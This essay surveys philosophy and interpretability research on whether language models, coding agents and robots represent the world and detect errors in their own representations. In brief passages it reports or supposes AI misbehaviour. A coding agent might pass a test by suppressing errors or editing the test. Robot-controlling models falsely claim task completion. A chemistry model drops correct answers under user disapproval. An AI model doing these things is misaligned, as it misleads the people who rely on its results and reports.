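The best-known study to combine the two methods, by Li and colleagues in 2023, used the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each captures the other's discs by trapping a line of them between two of their own. The researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to give legal moves a high probability.

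Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or blank. The probes misclassified about 1.7 percent of squares, or roughly one per board (64 × 0.017 = 1.09).

Goldstein and Levinstein explain why this result wasn't enough. The activations might have contained only a record of the moves, and the probes might have learned during their own training how moves change the board. The probes would then have computed the position themselves. So Li and colleagues edited the activations to change the colour of a square. The model's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even when the predicted moves were illegal on the real one. The model could also predict suitable moves for boards that no legal game can reach, so it can't have been repeating games it had memorised.

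Lin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the model uses thousands of separate rules, rather than a few general ones, to work out its moves from the board. Even if it does, those rules would still take the position of the discs as their input.

Deng, Hu and colleagues have since run similar tests on models trained on ordinary text, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. By grouping features that became active together across a handful of prompts, they found components for particular countries and for relations such as "capital city". Switching a component off changed the model's answers in predictable ways. Amplifying one produced answers that would be right for a different question, and amplifying a country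 and a relation together changed both the country and the relation in the answer. For example, if the model is asked about the language of France while "China" and "capital city" are amplified, the expected answer is "Beijing". An earlier version of the study, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, found most country components from the first layer and the more abstract relation components mainly in later layers.

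These experiments are good evidence that the model uses these components. They don't show whether the component for China is about the country or the word "China", because either would help the model produce the word "Beijing".

### Is the probe wrong, or the model?

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for when a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding tests for use by examining the effects of interventions, as Williams notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025).

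A researcher can use all three criteria together to distinguish a probe's mistake from a model's. Suppose it is Black's turn in a game of Othello. Square C5 is empty, D5 holds a white disc and E5 holds a black one. Black can play C5 because that traps the white disc. Suppose also that no other line makes C5 legal, so the move would be illegal if D5 were black. The probe wrongly outputs "black" for D5.

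The model's next-move probabilities help to show whether the probe or the model is wrong about D5. If the model gives C5 a high probability, it is treating D5 as white, so the probe has misread the activations. If it gives C5 almost no probability, it may be treating D5 as black. The researcher can check by editing the activations towards "white". If the probability of C5 then rises, the activations were probably wrong about D5 and the model was relying on them. If the probability doesn't change, the probe has found a direction that the model doesn't use.

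We can't draw this distinction from a probe's accuracy alone, because researchers usually score probes against the true state of the board. If a model is wrong about 5 percent of squares, a probe that reads the model's state perfectly will score 95 percent. A probe that scored 100 percent would be decoding the true board state from some part of the activations that the model wasn't relying on.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between John and Steve, makes a broader complaint about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. John imagines a network that cleans up noisy images and has an activation pattern for horses. A picture of a cow at night activates the pattern, and the network cleans up the picture as if it showed a horse. The network has made a mistake, but a researcher who wants a pattern that is active if and only if a horse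 is present will conclude that this one stands for a mixture of things. John says that correlational methods don't address misrepresentation at all. The speakers suggest asking what training optimised the pattern to do, though John doubts that this is necessarily the right approach.

A reader's comment below the dialogue proposes a different test, under which activating the horse pattern at the sight of a cow is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. The system is wrong if it confidently predicts a horse. But if it predicts brown fur and black and white spots with equal probability, the pattern may just mean "a horse, or a cow at night".

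The complaint is fair for probes but less so for interventions. When the network turns the blur into a horse, its later steps use the pattern as a sign of a horse rather than as a sign of either animal. This is some evidence about content, from the same kind of consequence that the reader's test relies on. Language models are a harder case for that test because all their predictions are about tokens. Steve observes that when a language model writes that the earth is flat, it may be predicting the next tokens well. If so, it has made no mistake by that standard, and the sentence is false only as its readers understand it.

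### Five conditions for representation

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world because they meet conditions drawn from several theories at once:

- Information. Probes can recover facts about the world from activations.
- Causal power. Editing activations changes what a model writes.
- Familiar patterns of reasoning. When GPT-4 judged whether an object counted as a mop, its shape and how someone used it mattered more than why someone had made it, as they do for people.
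- Structure. In models trained only on text, the activations for colour words have some of the same pattern of similarities as the colours people see.
- Selection. Training keeps the weights that reduce a model's prediction error, much as natural selection keeps traits that improve fitness.

Goldstein and Levinstein think it is irrelevant that mutations are random and training adjustments are not, because evolution and training both create a standard of success.

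Their argument makes it hard to deny that language models represent something, but it is less helpful about what they represent. Almost any state meets the information condition for a great many properties, and the theories behind the other conditions can assign different contents to the same state. The selection condition even seems to favor contents about text over contents about the world. If the function of the weights is to reduce prediction error, and that error measures the distance from a text, then the states have the function of matching text.

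Bender and Koller illustrate this worry with a 2020 thought experiment in which a very intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so it is hard to believe that it can think about coconuts, however well it uses the word. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a causal chain runs from cats to text about cats to the model's activations. They add that a clever enough reader of text can form hypotheses about what produced it.

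For the second reply they cite a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences generated by a process whose inner states never appeared in the sequences. After training, the arrangement of the activations matched that of the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to those hidden states. Training on symbols can therefore produce states that track the process generating the symbols. But knowing the hidden state is also the best way to predict the next symbol, so a sceptic can describe the same activations as a summary of what is likely to come next.

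### Colours, or words for colours?

Williams examines the structural condition more closely. A structural correspondence is a mapping that preserves relations. For example, if turquoise is more like green than like red, the activations for "turquoise" should be closer to those for "green" than to those for "red". Such mappings are easy to find, and Williams gives two reasons not to infer content from them. The match may be a coincidence, or the activations may match how people use colour words, and match the colours only because that usage does.

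He therefore asks whether the system exploits the correspondence, a condition he adapts from Shea. First, the processing must be causally sensitive to the relations among the internal states. Two neurons may differ slightly in hue, but the difference can't represent anything because nothing in the brain responds to it. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the internal relations match the external ones. A frog's neural activity might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that would not explain how the frog catches flies.

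Williams's evidence on causal sensitivity comes from work published in 2024 by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They gave language models a prompt that named Paris as the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the network added a particular vector to its activations. With the addition it answered "Warsaw", and without it "Poland". The researchers then took the vector from the Polish case and added it while the model was processing other countries:

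activations for "China" + vector = activations that produce "Beijing".

The method also turned "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". It often failed to change the answer but moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible tokens. In 37 percent of cases it had no effect. These networks therefore seem to make some use of the relation between a country and its capital, though nobody fully understands how.

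It is harder to establish how success depends on the match, because the answer varies with the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. The model still answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict the most likely next word, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

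Williams proposes to work out what a model's task is by looking at its training, as Shea does for animals that learn. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a huge collection of texts, and each adjustment depends on the token that followed. This stabilises a disposition to produce probable text, whether or not the text is true. In one common kind of fine-tuning, human reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. Williams thinks feedback of this kind could give a model tasks that depend on the facts. He concludes that there is a real possibility that a model trained on text represents the world, but that this still has to be shown case by case.

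How such a structure forms doesn't settle what it has the function of tracking. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that a model tends to develop a simple linear representation of a relation once the paired terms have appeared together about 1,000 to 2,000 times in its training data. The structure therefore depends on how often people mention France and Paris together, but it doesn't follow that the structure represents that frequency. A child also needs to hear about Paris before knowing where it is, and nobody infers that the child's belief is about the frequency of a word.

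Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation to success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but they are still using a map. Yetman offers four jointly sufficient conditions for a state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behavior. He stays neutral on whether models represent text or the world. A defender of Williams could answer that the upside-down map is a map of Toronto because of how its makers produced it and how other people use it. A language model's activations have no such makers, so something else must determine what they are about.

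### What does training select for?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that a model's history can determine whether it has representations. They ask how the vectors inside a model could be about dogs or elections, and not only about patterns in language. They answer that a state must carry information about something in the world, and that evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system.

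They think that text satisfies the informational part. People write about what they see and do, so text carries information about the world, and we too learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and instruments. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) agrees that an indirect causal link is no special obstacle, but questions whether anything gives a model functions directed at particular things in the world.

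Coelho Mollo and Millière reply mainly by appealing to fine-tuning for factual accuracy. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the world, so if training preserves a state because it helps the model give true answers, the state has been selected for information about the world. They argue more tentatively that text prediction can be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the board is the way to predict the next move. On this view, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. A model that receives images may learn only about patterns of pixels, unless training rewards it for more.

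*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, accepts the framework for the sake of argument but draws a different conclusion. It argues that activations in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together), and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their ratings of a model's answers.

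An example shows why someone might say this about fine-tuning. Reno, Nevada, is farther west than Los Angeles, but many people assume the opposite because Nevada is east of California. Suppose two groups of reviewers rate the answer "Reno is east of Los Angeles". The group that knows the map marks it down, and the group that makes the common mistake rewards it. The training signal reverses even though the cities are in the same place. If reviewers rate from memory, the world affects the signal only through their beliefs.

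Coelho Mollo and Millière could point out that every chain of learning has intermediate links, and that Millikan doesn't take the frog's signal to be about the image on its retina. But only real food could reward the frog's snap, while a reviewer's reward depends on what the reviewer believes, whether or not it is true. So on the function theorist's own terms, the ICML paper has the better argument where reviewers rate answers by what sounds right to them. Its argument is much weaker where developers score a model's code by running it, because a program that crashes will fail whatever anyone believed about it.

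Others think that human ratings can't connect a model to the world at all. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that the selection history of language models borrows its connection with the world from the raters. But content isn't borrowed simply because a human applied the standard, and what the raters were responding to matters more than who they were. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that fine-tuning is still training in predicting tokens, so any beliefs a model had would be about correlations between tokens. But the form of an output doesn't determine what makes it successful. A weather forecaster may produce only sentences, but we still judge those sentences by whether they match the weather.

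*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes an account of function that doesn't depend on history. A model has whatever function people design, deploy or use it for, and the function of each part is whatever it contributes to that. These people don't need to know how the part works. Roman concrete lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know this, but the minerals still served the Romans' purpose. Similarly, if people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, a state that helps by carrying information about cities misrepresents when it gets a city wrong. This fits the way engineers look for faults in models. But it makes the state's content depend on users' intentions, so it can't show that a model has original content.

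### A city in the wrong place

Suppose that in a fine-tuned model, L puts Reno at 117 degrees west and Los Angeles at 118. Their true longitudes are about 120 and 118. Asked which city is farther west, the model answers "Los Angeles". When researchers shift L's value for Reno three degrees west, the model answers "Reno", so it uses L. Suppose also that most texts comparing the two cities make the same mistake, as do most of the reviewers who rated the model's answers.

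| What fixes the content of L | What L represents | Is L wrong about Reno? |
|---|---|---|
| The closest statistical match | Where texts place cities | No |
| Asymmetric dependence | Where texts place cities | No |
| Structural match, if the task is to predict text | Patterns in the use of city names | No |
| Structural match, if the task is to answer correctly | Where cities are | Yes |
| Selection for accurate answers | Where cities are | Yes |
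| Selection for answers that fit human beliefs | Where people think cities are | No |
| Use in a route planner | Where cities are | Yes |

Under a statistical theory like Usher's, what L represents depends on the figures. Suppose L puts 960 of 1,000 pairs of cities in the same order as most texts do, and 940 in the same order as the map. On this theory, L then represents the order in the texts. With a more careful set of texts and a noisier L, it could instead represent the order on the map.

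Fodor's test involves imagining broken links. Training would produce a different L if writers changed their descriptions of Reno while the town stayed where it was, but the same L if the town moved and writers kept repeating the old descriptions. The link from places to L therefore depends on the link from texts to L, and not the reverse. The same problem arose with retinal images and cows, and Fodor could again reply that no single kind of text is indispensable.

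Goldstein and Levinstein hold that activations can be true or false of the world, which suggests that L is wrong, but they don't choose one row, and the conditions they list are compatible with most rows of the table. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the further possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept. L might track some blend of distance, state borders and how often people mention two cities together, in which case "longitude" would be the researchers' label for something that only resembles longitude.

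The theories disagree about Reno because the map, the texts and the reviewers do not all put it in the same place. If L put Reno in Ohio, where none of them puts it, L would be wrong on every row. If L had the right longitude and the model still gave the wrong answer, the error would come from a later step, and L would not be wrong on any row about where cities are.

Probing or editing L can't settle which row is right where they differ, because each is consistent with the same readings and effects. Researchers would have to examine the training to find out whether the ratings that preserved L followed the map or the reviewers' beliefs in cases like Reno's. None of the verdicts depends on whether the model could detect that it had put Reno in the wrong place.

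## Do current AI systems detect errors in their own representations?

Bickhard objects that a trained neural network only sorts its inputs, and that no such network "takes anything to be on the other end of its inputs". He was writing in the 1990s about networks that turned an input into an output and then stopped. In a language model, each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next step. A coding agent, a language model that a program connects to tools in a loop, also runs the code it writes and reads the result. Some robots predict the effect of a movement and then observe the actual effect. In each case, a later state could conflict with an earlier one.

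Whether these systems use such conflicts to detect errors in their own representations is partly an empirical matter. Four questions help in judging the evidence:

- Is the error signal inside the system?
- Does the system use the signal, or can only a researcher's probe read it?
- Does it concern what one of the system's states represents, or only the quality of an output?
- Can the world set it off, or only more text?

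### Hidden states that predict a wrong answer

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had language models solve maths problems step by step. They then trained a probe on 100 problems to tell from the activations whether the final answer was wrong, and tested it on 200 others. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 0.95, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.67. Its stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 when its answer was wrong and 4.87 when it was right.

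In a smaller test, the signal was already present after the first step of reasoning, where the activations gave a score of 0.79, compared with 0.80 at the end of the solution. A classifier given only the text of the first step scored 0.59.

An early signal might reflect the difficulty of the problem rather than a mistake in solving it. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), before a model had written any code, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.88 whether the code would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.66. Since there was no code yet to contain a mistake, the probe was reading something more like a forecast.

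Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though. Yuan and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 50 problems. On the problems that Qwen2.5-3B got right only some of the time, its wrong solutions had an average error score of 0.48, against 0.28 for its right ones. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern early in the reasoning. Once the baseline includes question difficulty, the activations add little when the probe compares answers to different questions, but still help to separate two answers to the same question.

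These results still don't connect the signal with any particular representation. Suppose a model misreads "three dozen eggs" as 30 eggs and calculates a price from that. The signal could indicate that the model's state for the number of eggs is wrong, or only that the solution is likely to fail. The researchers trained their probes on whether the final answer was right, so a high score doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

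### Does the model use the signal?

Yuan and colleagues tried to use the signal they had found to improve the models' answers. Subtracting the probe's error direction from the activations changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Using the probe to pick the best of 12 solutions gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62 percent, while a majority vote among the same number gave 75 percent. Asking the model to try again lowered its accuracy by 3 points. Replacing its activations with those from a correct solution cut accuracy from 65 to 35 percent. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

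The conclusion is stronger than the results justify. A model could use an error signal to decide when to hedge, even if removing the signal didn't repair its arithmetic. In one test on a larger model, subtracting the error direction even raised accuracy from 33 to 47 percent. The results do suggest that these models make poor use of information that a simple probe can read. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, because a probe for correctness made it possible to shorten the models' reasoning considerably.

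The evidence for use is better in Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions, and it answered 75.5 percent correctly. They then showed the model its own answers and asked whether each was right. It accepted 98 percent of its right answers and also 68 percent of its wrong ones. It therefore missed most of its errors, but its rejections were informative:

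P(wrong | rejected) = (0.245 × 0.32) / (0.245 × 0.32 + 0.755 × 0.02) ≈ 0.84.

The model changed 97 percent of the answers it recognised as wrong, but only about a third of its changes to wrong answers produced a right one. Its accuracy after the second attempt was 79.2 percent.

To find out which activations affected the model's judgement, the researchers replaced the model's input for the answer with averages, which left it barely able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They then restored the original activations only at the line break after the answer, and this recovered about 74 percent of the lost ability. Restoring certain later positions recovered none of it, even though a probe could also predict the model's judgement from those positions. The experiment therefore distinguishes a signal that can drive the model's judgement from information that only the probe was using.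 Removing the activations at the line break alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same signal.

Researchers have also changed a confidence signal directly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions that it could decline to answer. They took the difference between its average activations on 25 high-confidence trials and on 25 low-confidence trials. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations on new questions, it declined 66.5 percent of them, compared with 7 percent when they added it. They chose the trials by comparing the model's confidence in an answer with its confidence in declining, so the difference may partly encode a tendency to decline. In their analysis, shifts in confidence account for about two-thirds of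 the effect.

This model, then, has an internal signal about whether an answer is right, and it uses that signal. If a false state about Australia leads the model to write that Sydney is the capital, its rejection of the answer is indirect evidence that the state is false. But a model can also give a wrong answer because a later step misused a correct state, and a rejection doesn't show which happened.

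### Detecting a change in its own activations

Some experiments test whether a model can detect changes to its internal states. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added activations for a concept to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the earlier part of a conversation. When asked later, the model almost always denied that anyone had done this. When the prompt also included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the text the same but altered activations at one of ten positions. They found that one small group of attention heads, which move information between positions, influences whether the model reports a change, and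 another group helps it report where the change is.

But a changed state isn't necessarily a false one. If researchers added the concept "bread" while a model was reading about a bakery, the model would be correct to report tampering, even though nothing in it misrepresented the text. These experiments show that some models can detect interference with their states, which is different from detecting that a state misrepresents its target.

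An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a case of failed expectation. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word into a model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. When they also injected the word's concept into activations from before the word appeared, the model said it had meant the word and made up a reason. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 therefore seems to compare a word in its answer with its own earlier state. A network that does this does more than sort inputs, which counts against Bickhard's description. But the comparison involves only the model's processing of text, and a word can match what the model was about to write and still be false.

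### Correcting an answer without help

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without outside feedback. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models and found that whether such self-correction helps depends on the task.

The gains were largest on a logic task called SAT, in which the model must choose truth values that make a formula true. For the formula (A or not B) and (B or C), a model that proposes that A is true and B and C are false can check each bracket and find that the second fails. On this task, a second attempt raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6 to 93.6 percent, and that of Mistral Large from 34.6 to 65.0 percent. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku's accuracy fell from 35.0 to 34.5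 percent, because it corrected 12.75 percent of the answers but changed 13.25 percent from right to wrong.

Haiku changed no correct answers to wrong ones on the logic task. It probably would have changed some if it had solved each problem from scratch, so it seems to have checked its answers. The check compares a proposed solution with a formula, and both are in the text. It can detect that the values of A, B and C don't fit the formula, but those letters don't stand for anything in the world, so there is nothing in the world that the check could get wrong.

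A model can give a better answer on a second attempt without having detected an error in the first. In *The Calibration Floor* (2026), a second attempt raised the score of Hy3, a large model, by 8 points on 200 maths problems. Yet among the 72 percent of problems where both answers were readable, Hy3 changed none of its answers. The gain came from answers that the scoring program couldn't read the first time. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that three models detected between 10 and 82 percent of their errors, and that better detection didn't predict better correction. A version of Claude detected 10 percent of its errors but corrected 29 percent, presumably because a new attempt is sometimes right by luck.

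A model can check its answers using its own internal components. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to write out whether each attempt had succeeded. Disabling as few as three attention heads stopped it from verifying its answers.

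Models are also inconsistent about which errors they catch. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models can recover from mistakes inserted into their reasoning. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), however, models often left an error uncorrected in their own output but corrected the same error when it appeared to come from someone else. They have the knowledge to detect these errors, but something in how they process their own output stops them from using it. They therefore meet the error-detection condition for these errors only if being able to detect them is enough.

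### Feedback from outside

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines an external observation as one that originates outside the inference that produced the answer. A failed test qualifies, but criticism from another model call qualifies only if that call has access to new evidence. Otherwise, the criticism is only another inference from the same record.

Even outside feedback may carry no information about whether an answer is true. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned between 22 and 32 percent of its correct answers and corrected only about 6 percent of its wrong ones. It treated the message as an instruction to change the answer, which is a response to the user's disapproval rather than to the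 accuracy of its own states.

Robots can give a similarly misleading impression. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) discusses a study in which a model rewrote a robot's program after a failed attempt. Each retry began with a fresh program and a reset scene. Feedback written for a different kind of failure led to recovery in 86.1 percent of cases, and so did a fixed message about the task. The study found no advantage in feedback that matched the actual failure. A real failure triggered the signal, but the model didn't need to identify which assumption was false to recover.

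More detailed feedback seems to help in other settings. On six simulated tasks in which flying robots handle objects, *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports success rates of 31.7 percent with feedback about the final outcome alone and 48.3 percent with a record of the program's execution. A fuller repair system reached 75 percent, and false claims to have finished the task fell from 25 to 5 in 60 trials. In another comparison the paper cites, a coding agent did better with text from the program or a text description of what had changed between camera images, but worse with the raw images. The text feedback still depended on the world, because what happened to the objects determined what the text said.

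Coding agents receive this kind of feedback constantly but don't always act on it. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), agents in 92 percent of successful runs responded to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible, compared with agents in 37 percent of failed runs. The difference may be partly because the successful runs had easier problems. In 24 percent of failed runs, the agent mainly repaired the wrong problem. *Wink* (2026) studied agents that had received a correction from another part of the system, and found that 37 percent of the failures to recover happened because the agent disregarded the correction. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has separate labels for an agent that dismisses a failed check and one that ignores it.

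### Robots that predict

A world model is a network that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change if it takes a given action. In *Ego-Vision World Model for Humanoid Contact Planning* (2025), a humanoid robot uses one to plan four steps ahead. It carries out only the first action, then makes a new observation, updates its internal state and plans again. If the model predicts that the robot's hand will meet a wall, but the wall is farther away, the next observation changes the robot's estimate, and the next plan uses the new one.

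This comes close to meeting all four demands. The correction happens inside the robot, it changes what the robot does next, it concerns the robot's estimate of its surroundings, and the world causes it. But detection may be missing, because the new estimate replaces the old one and nothing has to register that the old one was false. The robot's learned model of how things move also stays the same, so the robot may make the same bad prediction again. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar system that uses the observed next state to correct its predictor before the predictor guides the robot again.

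Other robots have a separate component that looks for failure. *FARM* (2026) examines whether a lightweight model can read signs of failure from the internal states of a world model with fixed weights. Such a lightweight model is an outside probe while researchers use it only to study the robot, but if engineers install it and let it stop the arm, the robot as a whole uses the signal. Whether information in a network passes the test of use can therefore depend on what engineers connect to the network.

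A robot also needs predictions that distinguish success from failure. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested world models on 484 simulated actions that fail. After fine-tuning on the official training data, a model predicted success for 80 percent of them. Training on failures reduced that rate to between 30 and 43 percent across four models. On a real robot arm, a related measure fell from 90 to 33 percent.

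Overoptimism makes a model bad at planning, but it doesn't prevent error detection. If a robot expects to grasp a cup and its hand closes on nothing, the outcome clearly differs from what it expected. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, though, the researchers identified the failures and retrained the models on them. To meet the error-detection condition, a robot would have to compare the expected and actual outcomes itself.

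### Who detects the error during training?

All of these networks went through training, in which a program measured their errors many times over. For a language model, the usual measure for each token is

loss = −log2 p(the token that comes next in the text),

where p is the probability that the model gave to that token. Suppose the model gives "west" a probability of 0.9 and "east" 0.1 in a sentence about where Reno lies from Los Angeles. If the text has "west", the loss is 0.15 bits. If the text makes the common mistake and has "east", the loss is 3.32 bits, and the program adjusts the weights to make the false word more probable. The loss therefore measures a mismatch with the world only if the text is accurate. For a robot that learns to predict its own camera images, the world itself supplies the correct answer.

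During training, the network produces probabilities for the next token, and the training program compares them with the actual next token, calculates the loss and changes the weights. The error is therefore detected outside the network. The detection is internal only if the system includes the training program, which engineers remove before anyone uses the model. A language model could also give a probability to every token of an error message it reads, which would measure how unexpected the message was, but the software normally uses only the model's predictions about what to write next.

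Theories differ on how much it matters that the weights are frozen after training. For a function theorist, freezing the weights removes no content. Bickhard looks at what the system's present organisation can do, so past training doesn't count as present detection. But a system with frozen weights can still detect errors, because its activations change from one token to the next. Gemma's weights were frozen when it rejected its own wrong answers. Buckner requires that the system also become less likely to repeat the error, which is harder for a frozen network. An agent might meet this requirement by saving a note to a file that it reads at the start of each session, if the file counts as part of the agent.

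### When a list turns out to be a dictionary

Suppose a coding agent has to display the first score in a game. It assumes that a function called load_scores returns a list, and writes load_scores()[0] to fetch the first item. But the function returns a dictionary that stores each score under a player's name. A test fails with the message "KeyError: 0", because no score is stored under 0. The agent opens the function's definition, sees that it returns a dictionary, and rewrites its line of code. The test then passes.

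The failure occurs in the program that the agent ran, outside the language model. The error message then enters the model as text and changes its activations, so the model now contains a signal of the error. The agent uses this signal when it looks up the definition and changes the code in response. The world also caused the signal, if we count a running program as part of the world. Nobody had to write that the agent was wrong, and the message would not have appeared if the function had returned a list.

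It is harder to show that the signal concerns what a state represents. The agent might have made the test pass by putting the line inside a command that suppresses errors, or by changing the test, while the model still represented the function as returning a list. The assumption might also have been right and the test wrong. *FeatureArc* notes that the outcomes an agent's checks expect may be mistaken.

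A researcher could look for a state, R, that differs depending on whether the model treats the function as returning a list or a dictionary. She would need to show three things:

1. R indicates "list" before the test, and editing it to "dictionary" makes the agent write different code.
2. R changes after the message about the missing key, but not after a failure that has nothing to do with what the function returns, such as a lost network connection.
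3. The change in R affects later work. For example, the agent uses load_scores correctly in another file without failing there first.

This would be good evidence that the agent had detected an error in R and not just a bad result. None of the studies of coding agents discussed above follows a single internal state through a failure in this way. They record what agents do after an error signal, which can show that agents use the signal but not what it is about.

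The whole agent fits Bickhard's early account of an interactive system fairly well. Its loop continues until the tests pass, and running the line of code presupposes that the function returns a list. When the code fails, the failure shows that something the agent presupposed was false, and the agent can respond. Bickhard could still say that the language model only sorts inputs and that the loop around it provides the interaction. That would fit his view that networks are useful parts of representing systems, but it would no longer be an objection to AI systems that contain them.

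### Verdicts for different systems

The table applies four versions of the error-detection condition to five kinds of system. A verdict is "unknown" if it depends on missing data, and "disputed" if more experiments wouldn't settle it because philosophers disagree about what should count. The table leaves out Bickhard's later requirement that a system help keep itself in existence, which few if any of these systems would meet.

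| System | Weakest version: a mismatch changes what it does next | Bielecka and Miłkowski: it responds to the accuracy of its own states | Bickhard's early account: it can register that an interaction failed | Buckner: it also becomes less likely to repeat the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with frozen weights | No | No | No | No |
| Language model without tools | Yes, for some errors | Unknown: studies mostly test answers, not the states behind them | Disputed: can its own text count as an environment? | Disputed: does a change that lasts for one conversation count as learning? |
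| Coding agent that runs tests | Yes, though not reliably | Unknown: does a failure correct the false state or only the code? | Yes | Disputed: do its saved notes belong to the system? |
| Robot that updates a world model's state but not its weights | Yes | Disputed: is replacing an estimate the same as detecting that it was wrong? | Yes, if it compares the prediction with the outcome | No, unless it stores the result |
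| Language model together with its training program | Yes | Disputed: does a mismatch with text make a state inaccurate? | Disputed: is predicting recorded text an interaction? | Yes, for errors in predicting text |
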